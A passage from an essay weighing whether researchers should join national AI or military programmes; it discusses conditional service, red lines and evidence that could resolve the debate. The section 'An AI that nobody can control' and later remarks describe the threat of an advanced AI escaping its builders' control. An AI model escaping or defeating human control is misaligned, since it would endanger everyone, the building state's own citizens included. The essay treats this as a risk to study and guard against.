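The quantum manifesto calls for public research to serve "the good of all humankind", not the geopolitical aims of whichever government pays for it. Altmann and colleagues, who defend German universities' commitments to peaceful research, argue that humanity can solve problems such as climate change only if all countries work together. They warn that Russian scientists whom CERN excluded after the invasion of Ukraine may now be more willing to do military research.

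Altmann and colleagues also report the opposite view. Germany's national academy of sciences and its main research funder argued in 2024 that scientists share responsibility for protecting the country's democratic order and can no longer pursue academic research purely for its own sake. Open science needs free universities, which an invading army could close. Most people also think they owe more to their own country than to strangers, much as parents owe more to their own children.

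A parent may spend more on their own child but may not injure another child to give theirs an advantage. In the same way, researchers can put their own country's defence first and still refuse to help it threaten others. Their obligations to their country and to people elsewhere conflict least in work that protects people everywhere, such as repairing flaws in widely used software, and most when a country wants AI in order to dominate its rivals. Karp and Zamiska hope that the United States and its allies will remain as dominant in this century as they were in the last, but a researcher in India or Brazil has little reason to share that hope.

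### An AI that nobody can control

The remaining argument against a duty applies mainly to the most advanced AI. A state builds strategic AI to gain power, but if the builders can't control the system, finishing first brings no security and may endanger the state's own citizens along with everyone else. Saunders writes that he fears an authoritarian state with dangerous technology, but is more afraid that both sides will escalate and cut corners on safety.

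He would therefore demand very strong evidence before anyone took such a risk. The expected benefits should be perhaps ten times the expected harms, because errors in the estimates could easily reverse a close comparison. He thinks even a one in 1,000 chance of ending the world would probably have been too high for the first atomic test. For AI, the best evidence he considers realistic is a safety argument backed by experiments and broadly accepted by the scientific community. He considers it unacceptable for developers to patch only the dangerous behaviour they find, because if they don't understand its cause, they can't know how many similar problems remain.

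Before the atomic test, physicists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Saunders says they ruled it out beyond reasonable doubt. A reader of his essay replied that Enrico Fermi and others were still checking the calculations on the day of the test, and that a later report called for further work. Physicists had a theory for estimating the danger, but AI researchers have nothing comparable for a system more capable than themselves.

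Supporters of building answer, with good reason, that a country with a comfortable lead can slow down and work on control, while a country that is behind may feel it has to hurry. If a careless rival would otherwise come first, helping a careful country could reduce the danger for everyone. Some strategic programmes, including DARPA's AI Forge, also pay for research on control.

That answer depends on the leader using its lead to be careful. Saunders suggests that companies with a large lead should stop making their models more intelligent and work on making existing ones more reliable. A researcher could ask a national programme whether it has a similar plan, and treat a vague answer as a reason to stay out. The argument has little force against simpler systems, such as software that spots vehicles in drone footage, which can fail badly but won't escape its operators' control.

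### Conditional service

Researchers who take both the threat and the dangers seriously can join with conditions. They would state the purpose of their work, set limits on it, fix a date for reviewing it and keep the right to leave. Supporters of this position reject a standing duty either to build or to refuse, because they think whether researchers should take part can change while the work is under way.

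People on both sides can object to conditional service. An armed service can't plan around engineers who might quit during a war, though a notice period would largely solve that problem. Forge's argument is harder to answer, because a design stays behind when its designer leaves. When Rotblat left Los Alamos, he could not take back the work he had done there. Conditional service lets researchers withhold only future work, so they need to set their most important limits before they hand anything over.

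Companies have tried something similar. On 26 February 2026, Altman told OpenAI's staff that its "main red lines" included mass surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). After OpenAI announced its Pentagon agreement the next day, employees who had relied on those limits had to work out whether the contract contained them. Researchers who have conditions should write them into their own agreements.

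The biggest problem is that people rarely leave a project once its purpose has lapsed, as happened at Los Alamos after Germany's defeat. Saunders wants racers to write down in advance what would make them stop, such as a lead so large that they no longer need to hurry, or a change in themselves or their adversaries that makes winning less valuable. One reader of his essay suggested holding a special meeting whenever a reason for racing disappears, so that everyone has to reconsider.

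A meeting would help, but the people attending it would have spent years on the project. Saunders himself warns that people who have spent a long time building something can't be trusted to think critically about its dangers. Somebody without a stake in the project should run the review.

A better safeguard is to make leaving the default. If appointments end after two years unless both sides renew them, researchers can leave without resigning. The Pentagon's War Force programme already uses two-year appointments, though for other reasons. Officers in Detachment 201, by contrast, have to ask to leave early.

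Researchers also have to be able to afford to leave. Saunders says that OpenAI threatened departing employees with the loss of shares worth millions of dollars if they ever criticised the company, and kept these terms secret from current staff. An employee who planned to resign and explain why would have learned only when leaving that they could lose their shares for it. The company began to withdraw the terms after they became public.

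Saunders lists warning signs that should make people consider leaving, and the first is that others are withholding important information from them. This raises a further difficulty, because such secrecy is normal on a classified project. A reviewer with security clearance and full access could tell the staff whether the project still has its original purpose without revealing the evidence.

With these protections, conditional service seems to me the most reasonable position for a researcher who believes a threat is real. It is important to choose a condition that people can observe, such as "until Germany surrenders" in 1943. "Until our lead in AI is secure" is a bad condition because a government can always say its lead is not secure yet.

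### What evidence would change people's minds?

Supporters and opponents of building powerful AI disagree about several facts, including how close hostile states are to AI that would give them a decisive advantage. Regular counts of advanced chips and working data centres would help answer that question, as would independent tests of each country's best models and an estimate of how much the countries that are behind depend on copying. If this evidence showed that a rival was about to overtake, opponents would have to explain how refusing to build could keep anyone safe. Supporters would lose their main reason to hurry if it showed a wide and growing gap.

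They also disagree about whether rivals respond to restraint. Two governments could test this by agreeing to a small limit that each could check, such as a cap on the computing power used for one training run. If both kept to it, people who say that adversaries will always proceed should change their minds. Secret cheating would be strong evidence against the quantum manifesto's reliance on diplomacy and treaties.

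The most useful evidence about control would be a safety argument for a very capable model that outside experts had tried and failed to refute. Saunders and others who fear uncontrollable AI would then have less reason to stay away from a national programme. Repeated failures that developers could patch but not explain should worry even strong supporters of such a programme, because the state would be paying for a weapon it might not be able to control.

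Records of how governments use AI would test the claim that elected officials can be trusted with it. If an auditor found that the armed forces had kept to every limit for several years, that would ease much of the worry about complicity and lost control. Evidence of secret surveillance or careless targeting would weaken the case for deferring to elected officials.

Someone could fairly easily test whether careful insiders make a difference by collecting the safety objections that staff have raised on past projects and counting how often managers changed the design, delayed a release or did nothing. If managers nearly always did nothing, people who join a project to improve it from within would need another reason to join.

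Evidence won't settle whether people are to blame for harm they could have prevented. Even if a rival were close, the system safe and the government trustworthy, Forge would say that an engineer may refuse to design an air-defence missile and is not to blame for harm to the people it would have saved. Galliott would say the engineer should then help to build it.
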